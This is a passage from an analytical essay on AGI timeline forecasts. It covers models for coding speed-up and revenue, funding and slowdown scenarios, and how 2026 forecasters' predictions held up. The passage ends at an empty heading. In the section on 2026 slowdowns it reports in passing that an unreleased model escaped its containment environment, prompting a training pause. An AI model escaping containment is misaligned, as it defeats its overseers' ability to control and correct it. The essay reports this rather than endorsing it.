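Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless developers deliberately slow down or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, no architectural breakthrough arrives, and companies find nothing new that is worth spending on. The forecast therefore depends partly on breakthroughs, although the model's equation has no term for them. He is optimistic because developers have already scaled up pre-training,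 training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the time models spend thinking. He thinks one or two more such dimensions could keep progress going. If he is right, the most useful ideas are the ones that give companies something new to spend on.

Neither model has much of a track record. Kwa would like to test his model on earlier data, but there is almost none because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to challenge the core assumptions of such models and publish how changing each assumption affects the results, as happens with climate models.

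### From a coding speed-up to a date

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues adopted a measure that they trust more than time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. If the speed-up is now u, the excess doubles every d months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, the wait in months is

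d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the speed-up's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

| Speed-up that marks the Automated Coder | Doublings needed | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
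|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.17 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The project's full model gives 32 in the median case, which Kokotajlo thinks is a little too high. The choice hardly matters, since more than tripling the threshold adds only nine months.

The other two inputs matter more. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present speed-up is 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study of programmers. METR thought that study underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, while starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, moves it to September 2027. If the excess doubled every ten months instead of every five, and the present speed-up were 2, the Automated Coder would arrive in early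 2030.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was unusually good even by Anthropic's standards, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months in deference to colleagues. The two surveys also differed, since the earlier figure is the median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the later one is a geometric mean.

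One of the AI Futures Project's readers raised a more basic objection, that however much AI speeds up programmers, this doesn't show that it can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over more of the work and will eventually do all of it, so the speed-up is a fair measure of how much is left. The reader answered that building a component to somebody's plan is a different job from planning the whole system.

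Under Amdahl's law, AI can speed up coding 20-fold only if it takes over at least 95% of the time people used to spend on it. If the last tenth of that time depended on an ability that AI couldn't acquire, the speed-up would never exceed 10. The early doublings would look the same, but the curve would flatten before it reached 20 and the Automated Coder would never arrive.

The project's full model excludes this possibility. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a curve that levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so AI can eventually do every task. The AI Futures Project argues that it is unrealistic to expect people to always do some important coding tasks better than AI. This is probably a safe assumption for coding, because a computer can check so much of the work. It would be less safe for research as a whole, where some tasks consist of deciding what to look for.

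Forecasters account for such doubts by adjusting the model's results themselves. Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for mistakes that nobody has noticed. He did the same with the group's previous model, which gave a date of December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, when his own median was 2030. He also suspects that training data will slow progress more than it does in the model. Halstead thought that poor judgement and unreliable behaviour might become the bottleneck, and cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

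| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are within a few months of each other, but their late dates are 40 years apart. All three assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible, so none of the gap comes from different assumptions about regulation. Most of it must come from how much weight each gives to the chance that the trend fails for a reason the model leaves out.

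### Does revenue cause progress or measure it?

The project also estimates the date from AI companies' revenue. Lifland and his co-authors fitted a curve in which the leading developer's annualised revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each forecaster then guesses the leading company's revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, and the curve converts that guess into a capability level, which is used to estimate the date.

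The index was rising by 15 points a year in August, so the curve implies tenfold growth a year, the same rate at which Anthropic's revenue had grown for several years. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used a rate of five to seven times a year. If the Automated Coder corresponded to ten times today's revenue, it would arrive in 12 months at tenfold growth and in a little over 15 months at sixfold growth.

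This calculation includes the effect of capability on revenue but not the effect of revenue on capability. The model takes the growth of compute and staff from projections made in advance, which Halstead describes as rough and a little out of date. If a company's sales collapsed, its data centres in the model would stay the same. Kwa's simpler model also leaves out feedback from the wider economy, although he notes that Epoch AI's GATE model includes it. So the AI Futures Project, which has some of the earliest dates of any forecasting group, gets them without using the incentive argument, and incentives are only implicit in its projections of compute and staff.

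Revenue can both reflect progress and fund it, but it can also grow without any progress. If a company sells the same model to twice as many customers, its revenue doubles and its capability stays the same, yet the curve would register a gain of 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress. That gain would not exist when the money comes in, though it may follow if the company spends the money on chips and researchers and they produce better models. Investors have so far paid for data centres well ahead of sales, so the revenue that drives progress is mostly revenue they expect in the future.

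Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers. Their readers add that revenue can rise because customers are running trials or suppliers are financing them, and that competition can hold it down even as models improve. Revenue is also a poor indicator of whether AI still needs new ideas, because customers pay for what a model can do now. A model that never learns on the job could earn a great deal before anyone found out whether that limitation mattered.

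Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also rely on the same compute projections. Lifland and his co-authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased. They also admit that Lifland had seen the simple calculation's result before he set his own inputs for coding speed-up.

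### The November update

Three months later, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace moved the forecasts sharply. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. They all now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

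They used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research of each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
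| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most care. It keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model, and treats the 1.7 as a fact. METR's estimate could be wrong, since much of the evidence behind it had several plausible interpretations. If the chance of such a speed-up was 4% beforehand, and a report like METR's was ten times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, the chance that the speed-up was real would be 29%. One could give the 4% little weight because a model that had missed so much was probably badly built, but its surviving runs would then deserve little weight too. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, and most of them still give 2027.

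Lifland and his co-authors looked for the reason their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusions. In December 2025, the new model had dated full coding automation three to five years later than their previous one, in large part because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. That lower expectation probably contributed to the miss, since Anthropic seems to have been at that stage.

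The August inputs lead to the same conclusion. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and experimental compute, and the growth rates from the earlier example, doubling research labour makes overall progress only 1.18 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 1.44 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, AI has to multiply labour by nearly 7. Kokotajlo had estimated a twofold speed-up in coding, and research involves more than coding. So either AI was helping far more than he thought, labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

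Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, favours something like the last of these and thinks that growth in the compute used for experiments, as opposed to training, is a likely cause. If he is right, part of Anthropic's acceleration came from spending on chips and will continue only while the company keeps adding them. Attributing that part to AI when extrapolating would overstate the strength of the feedback loop.

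He also objects to the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more research milestone. People who expect AGI late usually dispute this, because they think AI will need data from other fields that even a brilliant automated researcher can't produce in a data centre. METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't change their minds. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear measures of success will be a bottleneck, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

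Other forecasters did change their minds. Cotra, whose median forecast in 2020 was three decades away, wrote in November 2026 that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected AGI within a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Naam, however, points out that between June and October 2026 the length of task that models could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Both observations could be accurate, because AI may speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks and still be far from doing a long one alone.

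### A trend and a missing idea

None of these models has a term for an idea that may or may not be missing, but it is easy to write one that does. Suppose AGI needs a trend in effective compute to finish, which happens at the end of 2028. Suppose also that, with probability q, it needs an idea that nobody has yet had. From the start of 2027, researchers have a chance h of finding the idea in any given year. Assume for simplicity that they can use it at once. Then from the end of 2028 onwards,

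P(AGI within n years of the start of 2027) = 1 − q(1 − h)^n

All the numbers here are invented, and the trend's date is far more certain than any real one would be.

| Chance that an idea is missing (q) | Yearly chance of finding it (h) | Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Median date | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 64% | End of 2028 | 2054 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 68% | End of 2028 | 2040 |
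| 0.8 | 5% | 28% | 2036 | 2067 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 35% | 2031 | 2046 |

A forecaster who puts q at 0.4 has a median at the end of 2028 whatever the value of h, because the chance that nothing is missing is 60%, which is more than half. Expecting the idea to take a century to find would move her 90% date without changing her median. This may be roughly how Lifland could have a median of 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90% date of 2070, although he attributes his late dates to possible errors in the model and not to a missing idea.

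For a forecaster who puts q at 0.8, the median date depends only on h, so finishing the trend a year sooner doesn't change it. With h at 5%, the median would still be 2036 even if companies built their data centres fast enough to finish at the end of 2027.

Spending affects this forecaster's median date through h. If doubling the search doubles h from 5% to 10%, her median moves from early 2036 to mid-2031. If half the new effort duplicates existing work, h rises only to about 7% and the median is 2033. A company could therefore spend an extra $100 billion on larger training runs without changing her forecast, whereas spending a small part of that on many unorthodox laboratories could change it by years.

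The AI Futures Project's forecasters would probably object that h won't stay constant, because if the trend produces superhuman AI researchers, they can look for the missing idea too. If h is 5% a year until the end of 2028 and 25% a year after that, the median for q = 0.8 falls from 2036 to the spring of 2030. Spending on known methods would then help to find the missing idea. But if automated researchers are no better placed than people to find that kind of idea, h stays at 5% and the median stays at 2036.

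Under this model, a forecast could also change abruptly. If the trend finishes on time and AGI doesn't arrive, an idea must be missing. In January 2029, the forecaster with q at 0.4 and h at 5% would have to move their median from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2042. Real forecasters would move theirs more gradually, because they could always doubt that the trend had finished.

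## What would happen to the date if spending fell or developers slowed down?

Forecasting models mostly take the growth of computing power from projections made in advance, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters assume that companies will move as fast as they can. By late 2026 both assumptions looked less reliable, because technology firms were borrowing heavily to build data centres and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace. Both developments help to test the incentive view. If it is right, a fall in spending should delay AGI, and companies that profit from speed should find it hard to slow down.

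### The money in late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is more than twice the $300 billion a year that Sarma and colleagues give for AI infrastructure, although some of the new total is not for AI. These four firms and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

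OpenAI depends much more on outside money. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If investors stopped funding it and revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by about half to break even. Anthropic is safer because it had made a profit for two quarters in a row by September (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) and raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November.

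That month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others.

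Growth in the supply of computing power has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

### From money to capabilities

A fall in funding would affect the supply of chips slowly. Large data centres usually take a year or more to build, and firms order chips and electricity well ahead, so they have already contracted for much of what will open in 2027. They can cancel these contracts at a cost, but the chips they already own will keep working. If a developer goes bankrupt, a rival can rent its chips cheaply.

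The total computing power of AI chips in use would keep growing even if sales fell sharply. If sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, all the AI chips in use amount to about 13 months of sales at the current rate. If sales then halved overnight and stayed at that level, total computing power would still grow by about 46% in the first year and 31% in the second, ignoring chips that wear out, compared with 150% a year before the fall.

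Research could suffer sooner, because a company can move chips from experiments to paying customers within days. A loss-making company that runs short of cash has good reason to do so. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other work that would earn nothing that year.

Fewer experiments would then slow progress in methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, calculates that when the growth of compute changes, the pace of progress in methods takes months to make half of its adjustment. Developers need several more months to train and test a model that uses the improved methods. If funding collapsed in early 2027, cuts to experiments might therefore slow progress in methods by the end of that year, while the supply of new chips might fall mainly from 2028.

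### How long would the delay be?

Whitfill and his colleagues made the most direct estimate of the delay. Because they assume that progress in methods depends on compute for experiments, the growth rate of the time horizon is

γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and λ/β measures how strongly methods respond to experiments. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

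They tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since a developer trains every model in a family with the same methods. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off a little in the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which implies that growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than the trend suggests. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, and even week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

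More distant milestones suffer longer delays because more of the journey takes place after the slowdown begins. If the trend would have needed w more years from that point, and growth falls to a fraction s of its old rate, the delay is

w × (1/s − 1)

If growth halves, the wait for a milestone doubles, so one that was four years away arrives four years late.

The same arithmetic makes the forecast of 2033 look out of date. The study extrapolated from horizons that doubled every seven months, but METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, the 50% horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month by about September 2027, before the projected slowdown starts, so the slowdown would delay only harder milestones.

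Recent data also conflict with the study's main rule, that horizons grow in proportion to compute. Under that rule, horizons should have grown half as fast once the growth of computing power halved, but they grew nearly twice as fast. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI counts every AI chip sold, while the study concerns the compute one developer uses for research. Even so, the data are hard to reconcile with the idea that compute alone determines the pace.

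Whitfill and his colleagues assume in their formula that AI does not speed up research without more chips, which excludes one possible explanation. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once its time horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

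According to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company's models had improved markedly faster at predicting text in 2026, mainly because of long-running research and more compute. He said automation had contributed only a small part. He expects AI to begin making fundamental advances in this area as early as 2027. If he is right about what caused the faster improvement, a shortage of money would still slow OpenAI considerably. His account differs from METR's, but both could be right because they cover different companies and different measures of progress.

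The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how much methods rely on compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year investment in AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold, and methods have improved threefold. Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of about elevenfold a year. The table shows what would happen to a milestone that was three years away on the old trend if investment stopped growing but didn't fall.

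| What happens to progress in methods | Growth of effective compute per year | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| It continues at the old rate | 4.5× | 4.8 years |
| Half of it depends on compute for experiments and slows with it | 3.1× | 6.5 years |
| All of it depends on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume | 2.1× | 9.8 years |

The middle row gives labour and compute equal weight, as Cotra does, and assumes that research labour keeps growing as before. In a real downturn companies would also hire fewer people, although AI might more than make up for the lost labour. If AGI needs scale, less money delays it under any of these assumptions, by anywhere from under two years to almost seven.

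### Does heavy investment mean that AGI is near?

People sometimes overstate how strongly spending of $740 billion a year shows that well-informed companies expect AGI soon. The biggest investors are also the boldest forecasters, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a firm may spend because it would be catastrophic if a rival built AGI first, whatever the firm believes about the date.

A firm can have good reason to spend heavily on AGI even if it thinks early AGI is unlikely. Suppose a company would lose $2 trillion in value if a rival built AGI first, and that spending another $100 billion would cut its chance of losing that race from 100% to 50%. If the company puts the chance of AGI in the next few years at 10%, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 trillion, or $100 billion, which is enough to cover the spending. A company that puts the chance at 90% would spend the money too, so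 outsiders can't tell from the spending alone which estimate a company holds.

Fear of rivals also means five companies' budgets aren't five independent forecasts. If one firm raises its spending for a bad reason, the others may follow. Sarma and colleagues add that the largest technology firms have few equally attractive ways to invest so much money. Data centres can also earn a return from ordinary cloud services and today's AI products, even if AGI never arrives.

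A fall in spending would be ambiguous for the same reasons. Firms might cut back because they were disappointed with progress, which would be evidence for a later date. But they might also cut back because interest rates had risen or a lender had failed. Those cuts could delay the technology, but they wouldn't be evidence of how close it was.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies called for slower development (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has since dated a pause to September, so there may have been one long pause or two separate ones.

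In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

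In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Hours later OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. They write that the earlier pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argue that without shared rules cautious companies will fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

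### How strong is the commercial pressure?

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will give up some time without a law or an accident forcing it to. That counts against the strongest version of the incentive view, in which competition leaves firms no choice at all. But Anthropic was in a strong position to delay. It was profitable, many people thought it was ahead, and it had completed the largest share sale on record eleven days before (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's pause is better evidence in that the company was losing money at the time, but it was responding to an escape, which weakens the evidence.

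The delay is also short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If horizons at the frontier double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% during a six-week delay.

The date of AGI depends on which company gets there first, so the gap between companies matters more than the length of any one company's delay. If Anthropic would otherwise reach AGI in June and OpenAI in August, a six-week delay at Anthropic would move the date to mid-July, but a year's delay would move it only to August. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so if every American company stopped, AGI might come only 6 to 12 months later. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American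 advances, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models.

This is why both companies ask for common rules. The request is evidence of strong commercial pressure, because companies that could slow down alone without losing much would have less need to bind their rivals. Sceptics suspect the companies of self-interest. Karpf notes that Amodei wrote his September essay while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that the industry should police itself. 苏 reports suspicions that OpenAI wants common limits to buy time. On these accounts, a slowdown could help the leader keep its lead or the follower catch up, so even a sincere call for one is hard to distinguish from strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and has a mixed record of giving up revenue for safety.

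The 14-day wait may come to matter more than the six-week delay. Two extra weeks would lengthen a six-month generation of models by only 8%, but if AI shortened a generation to one month, they would lengthen it by almost half. The wait would therefore slow the feedback loop most when the loop was fastest, provided that Anthropic kept to it when a rival was not slowing down.

### Can developers make up the lost time?

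A pause delays AGI by less time than it lasts if research continues in the meantime. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, about a limit that Pachocki suggested on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a level of log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, that their models won't go below until developers can monitor them better. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and at about 0.76 OpenAI's models began to solve challenging mathematics problems one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which.

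Under such a limit, companies would still have a reason to look for better methods and save them up. If the limit lapsed or a company broke it, the saved improvements could all be used at once, returning progress to something close to the old trend. Anthropic's transferred staff could also go back to their old teams. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because the time gained may outweigh the faster progress afterwards, but they would add restrictions on research into new methods.

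They also think that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could then improve AI in ways other than pre-training. A limit on pre-training alone might therefore delay AGI very little. It would also be difficult to compare companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its error per piece, so its models would seem closer to the limit than they are.

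A funding crash would be harder to reverse than a pause of the same length. During a pause, companies keep their chips and can buy more. After a crash, they would have to raise money, sign contracts and build before computing power returned to its earlier trend. The incentive view could therefore be right that AGI's date is sensitive to money, even if six-week delays barely change it.

### If AGI needs an idea

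If AGI depends on a missing idea that is as cheap to test as the transformer was, researchers could still afford thousands of experiments after a crash, on a small fraction of today's budgets. Computing would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, so one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 or less in six years. University groups could then run work that only the richest companies can afford now.

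A crash might even speed up the search for alternatives to LLMs. Chollet believes that LLMs have drawn talent away from other approaches, and Scott Alexander expects companies to neglect new methods for as long as scaling works. If scaling stopped attracting money, some of those researchers would switch to other approaches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 researchers work on alternatives to LLMs. If a crash cut the total to 600 but raised the share working on alternatives from 5% to 15%, their number would grow from 50 to 90. The share would have to reach 8.3% to keep the number at 50.

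There is only weak historical evidence that a crash can help researchers find new ideas. LeCun and his colleagues trained their digit-reading network in 1989, two years after the market for expert-system computers collapsed. But they worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of a large telephone company, and did not depend on that market. Neural networks then lacked enough data and fast enough chips until 2012, so a crash that helped somebody find an idea could still delay its use by slowing progress on data and chips.

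Investors might also abandon unorthodox laboratories first, because a company without sales, as Safe Superintelligence was in 2025, depends more on new funding than one with paying customers. Researchers who lose their jobs may go into finance or ordinary software instead of starting again on world models. And if automated researchers are the most likely to find the idea, cutting their compute would slow the search no matter how many people joined it.

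A crash could therefore move the date in either direction. For the forecaster in the earlier example who thinks an idea is probably missing, a crash that halved the yearly chance of finding it would move the median date from 2036 to 2045, and one that doubled the chance by freeing researchers would move it to 2031. A delay seems more likely in a general financial crisis, when funding falls for every kind of research, and an earlier date seems more likely if investors lose faith in LLMs but not in AI.

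## Whose predictions have held up?

Nobody can test how much later AGI would arrive if funding in 2026 were halved. But people on both sides have made predictions that can now be checked, and some were badly wrong.

### Most forecasters expected slower progress

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

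Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel was less optimistic. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, but a model did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

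He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would fall back about halfway to the old trend, which it didn't. He also misread low scores. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same pace later takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

The institute's experts made a similar mistake about programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was smaller than it looked, but the model still reached the level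 forecast for 2030 about five years early.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight, as had many people who stress conceptual breakthroughs. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the change, in a July 2025 forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

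Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This also fits the economic skeptics' view.

### Company leaders were early, but not by much

Todd found that the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, four had missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then.

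Five forecasts is a small sample, and the site picks the most publicized ones. Marking them as hits or misses also hides how late a forecast came true. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, so Amodei's forecast came true about a year late, though only inside his own company.

Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is almost due. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The prediction Amodei made in January 2026 was easier to meet, because it covered several fields rather than most and allowed up to a year longer.

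These leaders gain from bold forecasts, which attract investors and staff. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will also look accurate when progress is rapid, whatever their reasoning. Some of the leaders' statements can't be scored. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells most AI chips, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

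### Why early and late dates scored about the same

The best evidence on whether accurate forecasters expect AGI soon comes from a survey by AI Digest. At the end of 2024, the group asked 421 people, most of them early in their careers, to predict the state of AI a year later. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

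| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

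The group's forecast for FrontierMath was nearly right, while Todd and most of his fellow panellists guessed too low when asked months later. The group's worst error was on AI companies' revenue, which even people who thought AGI was close had expected to grow more slowly. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

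That supports one part of the incentive view, that every stage on the way to AGI earns money. Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but that their usefulness grows at the slower pace predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports his argument, except perhaps on revenue.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group's slight edge could easily be chance. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about the scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. He differs from Eli Lifland largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards AGI,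 not because he expects models to do badly on them.

An observation can only favour one view over another if the two gave it different probabilities:

new odds = old odds × P(observation given view A) / P(observation given view B)

Fast-rising scores and revenue are only weak evidence for the incentive view, because many people who stress breakthroughs never denied that these trends would continue, only that they lead to AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that people who stress incentives would have given a 90% chance that scores and revenue would keep rising quickly through 2026, and people who stress breakthroughs would have given 75%. Seeing the rise would then multiply the odds in favour of the incentive view by only 1.2.

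### How fast was AI 2027?

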